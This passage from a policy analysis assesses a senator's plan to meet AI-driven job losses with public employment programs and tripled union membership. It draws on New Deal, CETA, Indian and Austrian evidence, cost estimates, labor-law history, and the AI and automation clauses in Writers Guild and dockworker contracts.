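| Comprehensive Employment and Training Act jobs, US, 1974–81 | Unemployed people, later mainly poor and long-term unemployed | Local public pay, up to a federal cap | None at first, 18 months from 1978 | State and local governments | About 750,000 at its peak in 1978 |
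| Rural employment guarantee, India, from 2006 | Any rural household willing to do unskilled manual work | Official minimum rates | 100 days a year per household | State governments and village councils | Over 50 million households in recent years |
| Marienthal trial, Austria, 2020–24 | Residents out of work for a year or more | At least the union-negotiated rate | The length of the trial | Regional public employment service | 62 people in the main evaluation |

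### How the New Deal programs worked

The New Deal jobs programs hired people quickly. In November 1933 Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's relief administrator, set up the Civil Works Administration, and by mid-January it employed more than 4 million people. Roosevelt closed it that spring, partly because of the cost. In 1935 he put Hopkins in charge of a longer-lasting successor, the Works Progress Administration (WPA).

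The WPA employed about 8.5 million people over eight years. Local governments proposed projects and paid part of the cost, usually for materials, while the WPA chose among the projects and paid the workers. Applicants had to show a relief office that they were in need. This kept out many married women, whose husbands usually held the household's one job, and people who had lost good jobs but still had savings.

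Hopkins wanted WPA workers to earn more than relief payments but less than a full-time private job paid, so that they would leave when employers started hiring. Unions objected that cheap public labor would lower hourly wages. So from 1936 the WPA paid the going local hourly rate but limited hours. A bricklayer whose trade paid $1 an hour and whose monthly WPA wage was $80 would work 80 hours and have the rest of the month to look for a better job. Congress ended this arrangement in 1939 and required nearly all WPA workers to work 130 hours a month, which set off strikes.

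Most WPA work was construction. Workers built or repaired about 650,000 miles of roads, 125,000 public buildings and hundreds of airports. Others sewed clothes, cooked school lunches and looked after children in nursery schools. The WPA also tried to give some white-collar workers work close to their old occupations by hiring writers to produce state guidebooks, musicians to give concerts and clerks to index public records.

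The Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) was narrower. Nearly 3 million young men worked in its camps, planting around 3 billion trees, fighting forest fires and building trails and park buildings. They earned $30 a month and had to send about $25 of it home, so the corps also supported their families. It took almost no women and mostly segregated its camps by race.

Both programs ended because the Second World War gave their workers other jobs. Congress stopped funding the CCC in 1942, and Roosevelt shut the WPA in 1943. The government therefore never had to close them in peacetime, with several million people still depending on them. If AI permanently reduces the demand for some kinds of work, Gallego's version may not have a hiring boom to draw its workers into other jobs.

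### Would public jobs take workers from private employers?

Crowding out occurs when a public program takes workers or work away from other employers. If every public job eliminated a private one, the program would not raise total employment.

Economic historians disagree about how much public relief reduced private employment in the 1930s. John Wallis and Daniel Benjamin compared cities in *Public Relief and Private Employment in the Great Depression* (1981) and found no sign that more generous relief had this effect. Todd Neumann, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor had better data for *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market During the New Deal* (2010), because monthly figures for a group of large cities let them follow each city after work relief expanded. They found that private employment fell and private earnings rose, which fits employers' complaints at the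 time that relief jobs made it harder to hire. Private employment fell even though unemployment was above 10%, which suggests that a steady public job was better than much of what private employers were offering.

The US program of the 1970s had a different problem. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) gave state and local governments federal money to hire unemployed people. A city could use the grant to pay a park worker it would have hired anyway, and spend its own money on something else or cut taxes. George Johnson and James Tomola estimated in *The Fiscal Substitution Effect of Alternative Approaches to Public Service Employment Policy* (1977) that, after about a year and a half, governments were doing this with nearly every CETA job. A year later, Michael Borus and Daniel Hamermesh showed that modest changes to the statistical method produced very different estimates.

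Richard Nathan, Robert Cook and Lane Rawlins used a more direct method in *Public Service Employment* (1981). They had observers in about 40 places examine how local governments were using the jobs, and estimated that about a fifth of the jobs replaced ordinary hiring. The observers had to judge what a city would have done without the money, which nobody can know for certain, but their estimate is still more believable than one that changes so much with the choice of equation.

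Congress responded to the complaints by reserving most CETA jobs for poor and long-term unemployed people, lowering the pay and limiting how long anyone could stay. These changes made it harder for cities to pass off ordinary staff as CETA workers, but the workers they got were less useful to them, and local officials lost enthusiasm. President Reagan's first budget ended the jobs in 1981. Gallego would face the same trade-off, since the people and projects a city values most are also the ones it would most likely pay for anyway. His interest in nonprofits may help, because Nathan and his colleagues found less substitution at nonprofits than in local government.

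India has tested a job guarantee on a far larger scale. The government introduced it in some districts before others, and Clément Imbert and John Papp compared the early and late districts in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs* (2015). Private work fell as public work rose, and wages for casual labor rose by about 5% in the dry season, when the program provided most of its jobs. Workers who never joined the program therefore gained from it, at their employers' expense.

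A later experiment found less of a conflict. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that made the program's payments more reliable. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced it in random order across 157 areas with about 19 million people. Participating households' earnings rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from outside the program. Private wages and employment both rose. The likely explanation is that a few landowners had dominated local hiring and kept both pay and jobs down. Once workers had an alternative, landowners had to pay more, and the higher pay brought more people into work.

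American supporters of public jobs hope for the same effect. In Senator Cory Booker's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, one benefit of a job guarantee is that public jobs would set a new baseline for wages and push private employers to match it. So supporters want some of what critics count as crowding out, and it is a real gain where employers have been underpaying people because they had few alternatives. But the Indian results come from villages with high underemployment, so they are a poor guide to how many American firms would raise pay instead of leaving jobs vacant. In December 2025, India's parliament voted to replace the program with one that offers more days of work but pauses during peak farming seasons so that farmers can find labor.

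Public child care jobs under Gallego's plan could draw workers away from private centers. The median American child care worker earned $15.41 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the public jobs paid $20 an hour and anyone could apply, private centers would lose staff, and parents would lose places there as the public program added them elsewhere. A strict eligibility rule would limit the loss of staff, since the centers' existing workers could not simply switch. A general $20 minimum wage would remove the pay gap but raise the centers' costs.

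Unemployment is 4.0% and the labor force is shrinking, so fewer idle workers are available than in a recession. A large program open to everyone would therefore probably crowd out more private work now than at almost any time in the 1930s. A small program limited to people who have been out of work for months would take few workers from other employers.

### What happens to the people who take part?

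The best recent evidence on a job guarantee in a rich country comes from Marienthal, a town near Vienna. It became famous among social scientists in the 1930s, when Marie Jahoda and her colleagues described how its people grew apathetic after the local textile mill closed. In 2020 the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year, and nobody had to accept. Participants took a preparatory course of about eight weeks, then got either a subsidized job with a private employer or a newly created one in work such as gardening, carpentry or renovation.

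Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the trial in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022). They matched 62 eligible people in pairs and randomly chose who in each pair would start first, to compare participants with people still waiting. They also compared the town with similar towns. Participants had more income and security, and reported higher social status, more contact with others and more structure in their days. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, with no sign that other residents lost work as a result.

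This is encouraging, but the trial was tiny, and much of the effect on employment is automatic because the program itself provides the jobs. The trial also can't separate the benefits of working from the benefits of having more money. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, relies on that distinction in *On AI* (2026). He argues that full employment should be the goal if AI causes major job loss, and that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, accepts permanent joblessness instead of counteracting it.

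An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh supports Sperling on the value of work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues gave some refugees a simple job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved mental well-being substantially more than the money did, and two-thirds of those working were willing to continue for a while without pay. The effect might be smaller for a laid-off accountant in Phoenix, because refugees in a camp have almost nothing else to do. Still, the study suggests that work benefits people beyond the income it provides.

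Public jobs have a much worse record of leading to ordinary ones. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed 207 studies of programs for jobseekers. Most of the studies compared participants' later employment with that of similar people who had not taken part. Training programs had little effect at first but did better after two or three years. Public jobs had effects close to zero, or slightly negative, however long the researchers followed participants. People in public jobs spend less time looking for other work, and private employers may place little value on the experience or take it as a sign that nobody else wanted the applicant.

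Public jobs can still be worthwhile despite this result. The studies measure what happens to people after the program, so they leave out the wages participants earned in it and the building or care work they did. Governments also tend to give public jobs to the people who are hardest to employ, and researchers can't always correct for this. But the result does mean that Gallego shouldn't count on the program to move people back into private work unless he adds something to it.

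Some groups have gained more than average from public jobs programs. Studies of CETA generally found that women earned more after taking part, while men gained little or nothing, possibly because many of the women had little recent paid work and the program gave them a work record to show employers, which the men already had. Graduates who can't get a first job also lack a work record, but an experiment from the same decade, Supported Work, gives reason to doubt that they would benefit as the women did. It offered about a year of closely supervised work to a randomly chosen group from among roughly 6,600 disadvantaged people. Mothers who had spent years on welfare had lasting gains in earnings, but young people who had dropped out of school did not, although they too lacked experience.

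Most evaluations also stop after a few years, which may be too soon. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (2024), by Anna Aizer and colleagues, followed CCC members for the rest of their lives by matching camp records from Colorado and New Mexico to census, army, Social Security and death records. Longer service did not improve the men's employment or wages in the short run, but those who served longer grew taller, lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes. Men who stayed may have been healthier or more determined to begin with, and the paper uses several methods to allow for this, including a comparison with a modern experiment. A more important limit in applying the results to automation is that many recruits arrived underfed. Regular meals and medical care probably explain part of their gains, and a young programmer from a middle-class family wouldn't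 get the same benefit.

### Would the work be worth doing?

Critics of the WPA called work that officials invented to keep people busy "boondoggling", and some of it deserved the name. But many of the schools, post offices and parks from the period are still in use, and American towns would have been worse off without them. Whether the work was useful depended mostly on whether a local government had a sensible project ready.

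Construction projects are harder to start quickly now than in 1935 because they need environmental reviews, detailed engineering and a lot of machinery. Modern road crews are also small and skilled. The WPA often used hand labor on purpose, to employ more people for the same money. A program that relied on hand labor today would build roads slowly and expensively, while one that used modern methods would employ few of the displaced workers Gallego wants to help.

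There is a good argument for the turn toward services in public jobs programs. Looking after children, visiting elderly people and helping in classrooms take many hours of human time and little equipment, there is plenty of unmet need, and current AI can't do the work. But these jobs don't suit everyone who needs work. Someone who has processed insurance claims for twenty years might be very good with small children or might dislike them. Children also do badly when their carers keep changing, so six-month placements would suit a food bank better than a nursery.

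### Would it suit laid-off office workers?

A job paying $20 an hour would help some office workers who lose their jobs to AI much more than others. Full-time work at that wage pays $41,600 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $43,000 for customer service representatives, $61,000 for graphic designers and $133,000 for software developers. The job would therefore replace nearly all of a typical customer service representative's pay but less than a third of a typical developer's. Many developers would be better off spending the time looking for work, at least until their savings ran out.

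Paying more to people who used to earn more would attract more of them, and the WPA did pay professionals more than laborers. But taxpayers earning $45,000 would then be funding public jobs that pay $80,000, which would be hard to defend. The low wage also has an advantage, because only people without good job prospects will apply.

The type of work is a bigger difficulty. The WPA could give clerks clerical work because only people could do it then. A modern version would be paying people to index old records or write up local history by hand, which AI can now do for a few dollars. Office workers would have to do something else, most likely in care, schools or nonprofits. Some nonprofits need people who can run a budget or organize volunteers, and a former marketing manager could help one that couldn't afford to hire her. There may be thousands of such positions, but probably not hundreds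 of thousands.

A public job makes sense for someone whose employer will be hiring again next year, but for a translator or junior copywriter whose occupation is disappearing, two years on a community project may only delay the move into a new one. Robert Margo's *The Microeconomics of Depression Unemployment* (1991) suggests that the security of WPA jobs kept some of the long-term unemployed from looking for private work even as the economy recovered.

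The program could reduce this risk by reserving a day or two each week for training, or by placing people in fields with good long-term prospects, such as nursing assistance, where the public job would be the start of a new career. The risk may be small for a 61-year-old. Retraining someone for an occupation they will leave in four years is rarely a good investment, and a useful public job until retirement might be better for everybody. A 24-year-old needs a short placement that ends before it becomes a habit, so a single set of rules would serve one of them badly.

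### What would it cost?

Neither the releases from Gallego's office nor Reason gives a cost for the program, so this estimate uses the writer's own assumptions. If each participant earns $20 an hour for a full-time year of 2,080 hours, wages come to $41,600. Adding an assumed 25% for payroll tax, benefits, supervision and equipment brings the annual cost to $52,000 per worker, or $52 billion for a million workers.

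The 25% allowance for overhead is probably too low. The employer's payroll tax on $41,600 in wages is about $3,200, and employers paid an average of roughly $7,900 for one worker's health insurance in 2025, according to the health research organization KFF. Together, those exceed the $10,400 allowed for overhead, before any spending on supervisors or equipment. With overhead at 50%, a million workers would cost about $62 billion.

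On the other hand, the government would get some of the money back. A single person with no other income would pay around $2,800 in federal income tax on that wage. With both halves of the payroll tax, roughly $9,000 of the $52,000 would return to the Treasury, and the government would also spend somewhat less on unemployment insurance and other benefits. This is a saving only if the person would otherwise have been out of work, because someone who left a private job at the same pay to join the program was already paying those taxes.

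The number of participants affects the cost more than any of these adjustments. On the original assumptions, the program would cost about $11 billion a year if it employed at once all 208,000 people in Goldman's count of AI layoffs since May 2023. If it employed all 15 million workers whose jobs Goldman thinks AI could displace, it would cost $780 billion a year, or about a ninth of current federal spending. A program with the same share of the workforce as the WPA had in 1938 would employ around 10 million people and cost more than $500 billion a year.

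Supporters sometimes also count the jobs created when participants spend their wages. Demos, a progressive think tank, promised 8.2 million "direct and indirect jobs" on this basis in *Public Jobs for Economic Recovery*. The reasoning is sound in a deep slump, when shops and factories have spare capacity and can hire from the unemployed. At 4.0% unemployment, much of the extra spending would raise prices or draw workers from one employer to another, so it would be a mistake to use a similar multiplier for a program starting now.

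Congress could limit spending by funding a fixed number of jobs, but the program would have to turn people away in a recession, when Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects most AI layoffs to come. A job guarantee would accept everyone, but nobody could say in advance what it would cost. Congress could instead fund a small program now and have its funding rise automatically in any state where unemployment passes a set level, as already happens with extended unemployment benefits. Local agencies would then have supervisors and a list of projects ready before they needed to take on large numbers of people.

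## Could union membership triple by 2035, and would that protect workers from AI?

Unions can bargain over what happens before workers lose their jobs, whereas a public job helps only afterward. Gallego wants the share of workers in unions to triple by 2035, which is very unlikely. It would have to grow faster than it did in the 1930s and 1940s, the best years American unions have had, and the legal changes he has described would produce only part of that growth. Unions with strong bargaining power have won protection against new technology, but mostly for people who already have jobs, and so far AI has mainly hurt people trying to get one.

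### Who belongs to a union now

In 2025, 10.0% of American employees were union members, or 14.7 million out of 146.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 32.9% in government and 5.9% in private companies. Each sector had a little over 7 million members, although private companies employ more than five times as many people as government does.

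Density rose by a tenth of a point from 9.9% in 2024. That could easily be noise, because the bureau asks only a quarter of its survey sample about unions and the federal shutdown prevented the October survey. Neither side of the argument over unions treated the increase as important. *Union membership stagnated in 2025* comes from CEPR, a progressive think tank, and *Great union inflection point or dead cat bounce* (2026) comes from Capital Research Center, a critic of unions that expects no resurgence.

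More than a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s. In 1983, the first year with comparable data, unions had 17.7 million members, or 20.1% of all employees, public and private. Membership has since fallen by about a sixth, while the number of employees has grown by two-thirds. Even if unions had kept all 17.7 million members, their share of employees would be only about 12% today. So roughly eight of the ten percentage points lost since 1983 come from growth in jobs that never became union jobs.

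Henry Farber and Bruce Western found much the same for earlier years in *Accounting for the Decline of Unions in the Private Sector* (2001). Unionized factories and railroads shrank or grew slowly, new jobs appeared elsewhere, and unions organized too few of the new workplaces to keep up. The law also became less favorable to unions. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which ban contracts that require every worker a union represents to help pay its costs. Arizona has had one since the 1940s.

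Unions are weakest in the kinds of work where AI has had the most effect. The share of workers who belong to a union is 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. It is 4.7% among workers aged 16 to 24, so young programmers are among the American workers least likely to be in a union.

### The arithmetic of tripling

Union density would have to grow by 13% a year to go from 10% to 30% in the nine years from 2026 to 2035, since 1.13 to the ninth power is about 3. The table shows how many members that would take if the number of employees stayed at its 2025 level. The first row is the goal from the *Middle Class Jobs Plan Memo* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

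| Goal | Density | Members | Net new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double private-sector density (June) | 5.9% to 11.8% | 7.4 million to 14.8 million | 7.4 million |
| Triple private-sector density | 5.9% to 17.7% | 7.4 million to 22.2 million | 14.8 million |
| Triple density among all employees (October, most likely reading) | 10% to 30% | 14.7 million to 44 million | 29.3 million |

To triple their membership by 2035 at a steady 13% a year, unions would need a net gain of about 1.9 million members in the first year and about 5 million in the last. In recent years they have won elections covering roughly 100,000 private-sector workers a year. If new laws tripled that number and unions lost no members, under 12% of workers would still be union members in 2035.

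Even if half of government workers in every state belonged to unions, as can happen in states with strong bargaining rights for public employees, unions would gain just under 4 million members. For total membership to triple, the share of private-sector workers in unions would still have to more than quadruple, from 5.9% to about 26%.

Shierholz, McNicholas and colleagues (2026) used the same target as Gallego's plan in *The case for tripling union membership*, a July report for the Economic Policy Institute, because it would restore union density to roughly its 1950s peak. They also cite a survey in which 43% of nonunion workers said they would vote for a union. That is about 56 million people, and if they all joined, density would be 48.7%. The true number is probably lower, because workers can lose their jobs for supporting a union. But even if only half of those 56 million joined, density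 would nearly reach the target, so a shortage of willing workers is not the main obstacle.

### The 1930s and 1940s

American unions have grown nearly this fast only once. In the government's historical series, which uses membership figures that unions reported, the share of nonfarm employees in unions rose from 13.2% in 1935 to 35.5% in 1945, growing by an average of a little over 10% a year. The share did not triple in any nine-year stretch of the period. It came closest from 1934 to 1943, when it rose to about 2.6 times its starting level.

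The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to organize and made it illegal to fire them for doing so. It also created the National Labor Relations Board to run union elections and order employers to bargain. Many companies ignored the law at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down.

Strikes helped unions win recognition even before the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act in April 1937. At the end of 1936, workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and stayed for six weeks until the company agreed to deal with their union. US Steel recognized a union a few weeks later without a strike. Unions gained about 3 million members in 1937. The new Congress of Industrial Organizations also recruited more broadly, signing up everyone in a plant, from machinists to sweepers, while older unions had mostly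 organized one craft at a time.

Wartime hiring produced the rest of the growth in union membership. Factories with union contracts hired millions of people to build planes, ships and tanks. Union leaders promised not to strike, and in return the government's National War Labor Board generally ordered that a new hire at a unionized plant would stay a member for the length of the contract unless they left the union in their first 15 days. Unions therefore gained members as these plants hired more workers.

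Little of this would help in 2035. A victory at a car plant in 1937 brought in thousands of members, while one at a coffee shop today brings in about twenty. Wartime hiring took place at companies that already had unions, but most American job growth is now at companies without them. Congress could repeat only the legal change, and union density rose by just half a point in the year after the act passed, before the strikes and the court ruling.

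### How workers form a union today, and where they fail

Private-sector workers who want a union start by signing cards that authorize it to represent them. They can ask the labor board for an election once 30% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit (the group the union would represent) have signed. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast. The employer then has to bargain in good faith, but neither side has to agree to anything.

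Reason points out that workers can already skip the election if more than half of them sign cards, but this requires the employer's consent. Most employers insist on a vote because the campaign gives them several weeks to change workers' minds. Gallego's proposal to certify unions automatically from majority cards would end employers' power to require a vote.

Certifying unions by signed cards would be partly a return to older practice. In its early years the labor board could certify a union on evidence such as signed cards, until Congress ended this in 1947. Opponents say a secret ballot protects workers from pressure by coworkers and organizers. This concern is reasonable, since workers sign cards in front of somebody. But employers also pressure workers when they campaign against a union, and they control workers' pay.

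Kate Bronfenbrenner studied about 1,000 union election campaigns for *No Holds Barred* (2009). Employers held captive audience meetings in 89% of them, threatened to close the site in 57% and fired workers in 34%. Much of her information came from union organizers, who are not neutral. But companies do have little to lose by breaking the law. Senator Ruben Gallego says they retaliate "without consequences", which is a slight exaggeration. Suppose a company illegally fires an organizer who earned $40,000 a year, and she soon finds another job at $35,000. Two years later, when the union drive may be long over, the company typically owes her the difference of about $10,000 and pays no fine.

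Several Canadian provinces have switched between certifying unions by signed cards and requiring a vote, which provides good evidence on how much certification by cards would help. Susan Johnson estimated in *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote?* (2002) that compulsory votes lower unions' success rate by about 9 percentage points. Chris Riddell found a drop of 19 points in British Columbia in *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures* (2004). Those are large effects on campaigns that take place, but American unions already win about three-quarters of their elections, partly because they drop the campaigns they expect to lose. Certification by cards would matter most if it persuaded unions to start many more campaigns.

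Canada also shows how far friendlier labor law might raise union coverage. Around 30% of its employees are covered, which is Gallego's target, but the private-sector rate is only about 15%. The average is so high because more than three-quarters of public employees are covered and government employs a larger share of the workforce than in the United States.

Winning a union vote is often easier than getting a first contract. Shierholz and colleagues report that new unions that reach a first contract take an average of 465 days, which leaves out the unions that never get one. After a year, workers can vote the union out, so an employer that delays bargaining may be able to wait until the people who voted for the union have quit. Starbucks workers in Buffalo voted for a union in December 2021 and still had no contract four years later.

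None of the October measures that Reason quotes deals with this problem, but two bills outside the plan do. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House passed in June 2026, would send stalled first contracts to mediation and then to an arbitrator who could impose terms. The PRO Act, which Gallego supports, also sets out a path to a first contract, adds fines for breaking labor law and overrides state right-to-work laws. His office says he has also introduced a bill to protect strikers' income and health care, which would help workers hold out longer. All three bills would have to pass the Senate.

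Gallego's ban on captive audience meetings would write an existing policy into statute, making it harder to undo. The labor board prohibited the meetings in a 2024 case involving Amazon, but a board with different members can reverse that decision. The board itself is also fragile; it had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025.

"Granting all workers collective bargaining rights" may be the most important phrase in the union part of the plan. Federal law doesn't give these rights to farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors, or state and local employees. Freelance translators and illustrators, whose work AI can often do, can't form a union with a legal right to bargain because they count as separate businesses. Federal employees have their own bargaining law, but President Trump revoked the rights of more than 1 million of them by executive order. The House voted 231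 to 195 in December 2025 to restore those rights.

Shierholz and her colleagues estimated that two of these changes, requiring every state to bargain with its public employees' unions and ending right-to-work laws, would together raise national union density from 9.9% to 14.4%. They call this estimate conservative, but the private-sector part looks optimistic. They assume that ending right-to-work laws would raise private density in the affected states from 3.4% to 8.8%, a gain of 5.4 points. But by their own figures, states that adopted such laws after 2010 lost only 1.8 points more density by 2023 than states without them. Right-to-work states probably have weak unions for other reasons too, such as hostile employers and little history of organizing, and these would remain after the laws ended.

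Their boldest idea is for the labor board to order an election at any company whose chief executive earns more than 100 times a typical worker's pay, where nonsupervisory workers would choose someone to bargain for them. About 30 million people work at such companies. If all of them joined a union, the share of workers in unions would just about triple.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

In June, Gallego was also interested in sectoral bargaining and told NOTUS that Germany and Sweden were his models. The article describes both as having no minimum wage because industry agreements cover workers. That is right about Sweden, but Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, partly because its agreements had stopped covering many low-paid workers. Those agreements now cover about half of German employees.

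In Sweden, unions and employers' associations in export manufacturing negotiate a raise first. In 2025 it was 6.4% over two years. Unions and employers in shops, hospitals and other industries then negotiate their own agreements close to that figure. Each agreement binds every company in the employers' association, and the company applies it to all its staff, whether or not they belong to the union. A company outside the association can sign the agreement separately. Local unions and managers often decide how to divide the raise among individual workers.

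Unions enforce the system by pressuring companies that refuse to sign collective agreements. Tesla refused, and mechanics at its Swedish workshops went on strike in October 2023. Dockworkers then declined to unload its cars, and postal workers stopped delivering its license plates. The strike was still going two years later, so the pressure doesn't always work. In the US, the Taft-Hartley Act bans most sympathy action, so Gallego would need another way to bring in companies that wanted to stay out.

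One way to set pay across many companies is through a government council. California created a Fast Food Council in 2023 for chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide, which employ about half a million people in the state. Four of its nine voting members represent workers, four represent restaurant companies and franchise owners, and one is neutral. State law set the initial minimum wage at $20 an hour from April 2024. The council can raise it each year by 3.5% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower, and can propose rules on working conditions to state agencies.

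This is much easier to set up than the Swedish system, because nobody has to organize thousands of restaurants first. It also differs greatly from bargaining, because the workers did not elect their representatives and the two sides don't sign a contract. The council has created no union members by itself.

Sectoral bargaining fits poorly with Gallego's union density target because an industry agreement benefits workers whether or not they join, which gives them less reason to pay dues. In France, agreements cover nearly every employee, but only about a tenth belong to a union. Sweden has both wide coverage and density close to 70%, but unions there also run the unemployment insurance funds, which gives people a separate reason to join. A version of the plan that emphasized sectoral bargaining might do more for fast-food workers while falling far short of its density target.

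The Institute for the American Worker, a right-leaning think tank, objects that sectoral bargaining stops employers from competing for good staff by paying more. That objection would be strong if agreements fixed everyone's pay, but most set a minimum and let companies pay more. A better reason for caution is that an industry-wide minimum that a restaurant in San Francisco can afford could put one in a poor rural county out of business.

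### What unions do for pay

Full-time union members had median earnings of $1,404 a week in 2025, about 20% more than the $1,174 for nonunion workers. That comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the workers or their jobs. Studies that compare similar workers have usually found a gap of 15% to 20%. Unions also raise some nonunion pay, because other employers have to compete for staff or want to keep a union out.

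Shierholz and her colleagues estimate that tripling union density would raise the median wage by 14.5%, or more than $7,700 a year for a full-time worker. They base this on the relationship between density and wages across states, where each extra percentage point of density is associated with wages 0.2% higher below 15% density and 0.9% higher above it. If density rose from 10% to 30%, the first five points would add about 1% to the median wage and the next fifteen about 13.5%. Almost all of the gain would therefore come from the increase above 15%, which unions are least likely to achieve. If density reached 14.4%, the median worker would gain less than 1%.

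The comparison across states also can't show whether unions raise wages, since states with strong unions, such as New York and Washington, have high wages for many other reasons. John DiNardo and David Lee used a cleaner method in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (2004), comparing workplaces where a union barely won its election with workplaces where it barely lost. Winning had almost no effect on wages. Close elections produce weak unions, so a union with 90% support may still raise wages. But a rapid drive to 30% membership would create many unions that had barely won their elections.

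### Hollywood writers and East Coast dockworkers

Two recent contracts show what strong unions can get on automation. In each case, a single union negotiated with an association representing most of the large employers in its industry, which is close to voluntary sectoral bargaining.

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't treat AI as a writer, and text from AI doesn't count as source material. The source material rule protects writers' pay, because a writer who adapts existing material earns less than one who writes an original script. Without the rule, a studio could have a chatbot produce a rough draft and pay a person the lower rate to fix it. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. The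 two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

The contract, which ran until May 2026, also set minimum staffing for many television shows. For example, a season of 7 to 12 episodes generally needed at least five writers. These minimums may have protected more work than the AI clauses did, because they applied no matter why a studio wanted fewer writers.

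The Writers Guild's contract did what it was designed to do for each script, but it could not protect writers from studios making fewer shows. The guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. AI had little to do with the fall, because the strike took up part of that season and studios were already cutting back after years of overspending on streaming.

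Dockworkers went further. The International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after they settle staffing with the union. According to the trade press, they must also add at least one dockworker for each new partly automated crane.

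This is close to the "human operators" rule that Gallego has said he would consider, except that the two sides negotiated it and can change it in 2030. Importers and many economists dislike it because American ports are slow by international standards. Automation may not fix that, since some automated terminals move no more cargo per hour than ordinary ones. But requiring one worker per crane removes much of the reason to buy the crane, and buyers of imported goods pay slightly more as a result.

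Dockworkers can win such terms because a port can't move. If they stop work, ships wait offshore at enormous cost, and shippers can't have the containers unloaded in a cheaper country instead. Insurance clerks have no comparable power because their employer can send the files abroad or to a software company on the first day of a strike.

Contracts in ordinary service work are more modest. In 2023, Las Vegas hospitality workers won advance notice of new technology and $2,000 in severance for each year of service if it eliminates their job. A housekeeper with fifteen years at a hotel would get $30,000. Shierholz and her colleagues describe similar AI terms in other industries, including retraining, limits on surveillance, and human involvement in hiring and performance decisions. A typical new union could plausibly win terms like these, which would soften a layoff more often than prevent one.

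Gallego's proposed duty to bargain over workplace technology would strengthen unions' position. Employers with a union already have to bargain over the effects of a new system, such as severance, but many contracts let management decide whether to install it. A duty to bargain over that decision would give workers earlier notice and some leverage, though the employer could still install the system if the talks failed.

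### Would stronger unions speed up automation?

The usual objection is that unions raise wages and so give employers a stronger reason to replace workers. This effect is largest when a person and a machine cost about the same. A 15% union raise would bring a typical customer service representative's pay from about $43,000 to about $49,500. If software can do the whole job for $5,000, the company will want it with or without a union. If the software costs $45,000, including the people who check its mistakes, the raise makes the worker more expensive than the software. AI services often cost far less than a salary, so in much office work, replacement depends more on whether the software is good enough than on wages. Wages matter more for warehouse robots and ordering kiosks, which are expensive to buy and maintain.

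Unions can also slow the invention of new technology. In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared companies where unions narrowly won votes with companies where they narrowly lost, and found that those where the union won produced about 9% fewer patents three years later. But in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with elected employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots. This may be because workers cooperate more readily when they trust that someone will look after their interests, or because well-run companies are more likely to have both employee representatives and advanced technology.

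There is stronger evidence that companies move work away from unions. In *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, Sean Wang and Samuel Young followed workplaces after union elections between 1981 and 2005. Where unions won, employment fell and the site was more likely to close, especially in manufacturing. The effect was larger at companies with several sites, and employment at their other sites rose. So some of the job losses that seem to result from union wages come from employers avoiding the union, which stricter labor law could limit.

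The case for sectoral bargaining is strongest here. In *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (Center for American Progress, October 2026), Aurelia Glass argues that bargaining helps workers keep their jobs or find new ones when technology changes, but that high union density is sometimes not enough. *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, another progressive think tank, also presents workers' bargaining power as an answer to AI. An insurer that agrees to retrain its claims staff when its competitors don't has higher costs and may lose business to them. A sectoral agreement that required every insurer to retrain its staff would remove that disadvantage.

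The argument works for competition among American employers that have staff, but not for competition from call centers in the Philippines or from a new company that handles claims with software and twenty engineers. An agreement on claims staff wouldn't restrict a company that never hired any. In industries where customers can easily switch to such a company, strict limits on automation would probably eliminate jobs at the firms that obeyed them.

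Swedish unions mostly accept this and bargain over what happens after a layoff. Under agreements dating to 1974, employers pay a small percentage of payroll into "job security councils", which give laid-off workers an adviser, help with applications and sometimes training. Since 2022, Swedes with enough work experience can also study for up to about a year on up to 80% of their pay, subject to a cap. The OECD reported in *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a new job within a year, one of the best rates among the countries it compared. Nobody knows how much of that is due to the councils, since Sweden has no similar group of workers without them. They would still be a better model for American office workers than the dockworkers' ban, because they don't depend on preserving the old job.

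### People who don't have the job yet

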